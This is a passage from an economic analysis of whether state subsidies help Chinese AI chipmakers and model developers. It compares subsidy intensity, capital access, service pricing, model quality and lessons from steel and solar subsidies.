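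The controls may make subsidies more effective in the longer term. Chan argues that they have slowed Chinese AI but also pushed the government and companies to build a domestic supply chain. If that effort succeeds, today's chip subsidies could produce results in the 2030s. Somala and Bye think Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, and Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close. Wang used to think the Chinese state was better placed to win in the long run, but now doubts it, partly because the gap in computing capacity is still widening.

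The evidence for late 2026 therefore suggests that capital and chips are the main reasons for the American lead. The claim that state support will give China a lasting advantage is mostly a forecast, and subsidy data for past years can't test it.

### Do Chinese chipmakers receive more for each unit of revenue?

Firm-level data show that Chinese chipmakers receive far more in subsidies, relative to revenue, than the worldwide average. The OECD's figure for them in 2021 and 2022 is nearly 10% of revenue, compared with about 2% worldwide, and the gap remains large even allowing for the disputed interest rate.

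The gap is harder to interpret than to measure. A three-year-old chip designer with $20 million in sales and a $4 million grant has a subsidy intensity of 20%, which may only reflect how young the company is. A rich company may have a low ratio even though it receives far more money.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on a company's access to capital. Two chipmakers might each have $1 billion in revenue, plans for a $300 million factory and a $100 million grant. The first can borrow as much as it wants, so it would build the factory anyway, and the grant mainly makes its owners richer. The second can raise only $200 million, so it can't build the factory without the grant. Both have a subsidy intensity of 10%, even though the grant leads to a new factory only at the second company.

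Chan says that Chinese AI start-ups have far less access to capital than their American competitors, so a given grant probably changes more of their decisions. But not every Chinese company is short of capital. Cambricon raised almost 4 billion yuan from investors in one share sale. To judge the effect of subsidies, researchers would need to compare Chinese and foreign chipmakers of similar size, age and product, and know what each could have raised without the state. The OECD could make part of that comparison with its confidential records, but researchers can't make it from the regional averages the OECD publishes.

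### Does support lower the price of Chinese AI services?

MAGIC can't be used to answer this, because it includes no developers or cloud companies. Adding them would help only a little, because Chinese AI services can be cheap without any help from the government. For example, Alibaba's AI laboratory and applications had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan from July to September 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of 10.5 billion, so the business spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan it earned. Alibaba's other businesses and its investors cover that loss.

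Any support for Alibaba's AI business would also be hard to see in the group's total. A payment of 1 billion yuan for AI would have equalled 23% of the AI business's revenue that quarter but only 0.4% of the whole group's.

Engineering lowers prices too. Many Chinese models use only part of the network for each token, as Chan explains, and store their numbers in less precise formats. Both methods reduce the computing needed for each answer.

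When a model's weights are open, researchers can compare what different hosts charge to run it, which company accounts don't show. Data centres full of American chips also run Chinese models (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). If a host in China charges 50 cents per million tokens and an American host charges 60 cents for the same model, Chinese subsidies for electricity or chips might explain some of the 10-cent difference, but they can't explain why the American host is cheap. Researchers would still have to allow for the hosts' profit margins and efficiency, and they would need each host's cost per token, which companies rarely publish. The comparison also wouldn't reveal subsidies for training the model.

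### Would Chinese developers survive without it?

Zhipu could probably have survived without its grants. Its new grants in 2025 came to about 3% of its net loss, and it could have replaced them by raising slightly more from investors. But grant totals don't show whether investors would have invested as much if they hadn't expected the state to help.

The expectation of state support matters most at DeepSeek. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, describes the company as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its valuation rests partly on the belief that the state will support it in the long term. Such a belief can be worth a great deal without appearing in the company's accounts as a subsidy, as can the unwritten guarantees behind state steelmakers' loans.

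According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and depend increasingly on customers abroad. Losing those customers or the chips they rent overseas could hurt many of them more than losing their grants. State money can even be a disadvantage. Some companies resist selling shares to the government because state ownership puts off foreign customers.

Support hasn't kept every developer in business either. The conference's exhibition had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. The available data don't include the accounts of the developers that gave up or the terms on which state funds invested in the rest. It would be best to compare developers that narrowly won state funding with similar ones that narrowly missed it, as researchers have done for the Innofund technology grants.

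### Does it bring better models?

Chinese models are closer to American ones than one might expect from the difference in computing power. AI Futures Project expects them to stay three to six months behind, BOFIT cites an estimate of about seven months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of up to nine. Subsidies are one possible reason the gap is small. Chan lists others, including more efficient models, smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

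A simple comparison between subsidised and unsubsidised developers could easily mislead. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. If the state invested only afterwards, a researcher making this comparison would credit the state for models built before it invested. Comparing parts of the industry can make subsidies look harmful even if they don't do harm, because governments often spend most where their companies are weakest. In China, chips get the most support and are furthest behind, while models get less and are close to the frontier.

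Support for chipmakers can also hold developers back. Graylin and colleagues report that developers spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips and still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips abroad. If Beijing pressed a developer to train on weaker domestic chips, the chipmaker would gain sales, but the developer might produce a worse model. A subsidy total for the whole AI industry would include any subsidy to the chipmaker without subtracting the developer's loss.

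To measure how subsidies affect model performance, researchers would need each developer's subsidies, computing power and research spending over several years, and its models' test results. They would then have to compare developers that began with similar staff and chips but received different amounts of support. No public dataset combines these figures for Chinese and American developers.

### Whether results from steel and solar carry over

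The OECD's market-share study and the research on shipbuilding suggest that subsidies can help manufacturers win customers from competitors. A subsidy on each tonne of steel, for example, lets a steelmaker lower its price, and buyers will often switch.

Developing an AI model differs from making steel because most of the cost comes before the first sale, and a copy of the finished weights costs almost nothing. If a model costs $500 million to develop and the government pays $50 million, the grant doesn't lower the cost of producing each answer. The grant may change nothing for customers if the developer would have built the model anyway, but if the developer was $50 million short, it allows a model to be built that otherwise wouldn't exist. The effect of a subsidy therefore depends much more on whether the company could have found the money elsewhere than it does in steel, so the average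 effect of steel subsidies is a poor guide to the effect of subsidies for AI development.

With open weights, the companies that benefit from a subsidy can also differ from the one that receives it. Suppose 1,000 firms that each pay an American developer $100,000 a year switch to a free Chinese model and each pay a cloud company $40,000 a year to run it. The American developer loses $100 million in annual sales, the cloud company gains $40 million, and the Chinese developer earns nothing. A study that measured market share by sales would show no gain for the subsidised company, even though its model had displaced a competitor's. If the cloud company was American, the study might show a gain for an American firm. To detect the displacement, researchers would have to measure use as well as revenue.

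Running a model is closer to ordinary manufacturing, because every answer uses chips and electricity. A discount on electricity lowers the cost of each answer, much as a subsidy lowers the cost of a tonne of steel. Customers can also switch between similar models quite easily, so a small difference in price might lead many of them to switch.

Results from manufacturing apply better to some AI-related products than to others. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) includes gas turbines, older types of chip and telecom equipment in its account of AI competition. The solar panel industry is a reasonable guide to standard chips that several factories can make, but a poorer guide to advanced AI chips, which differ more from one another.
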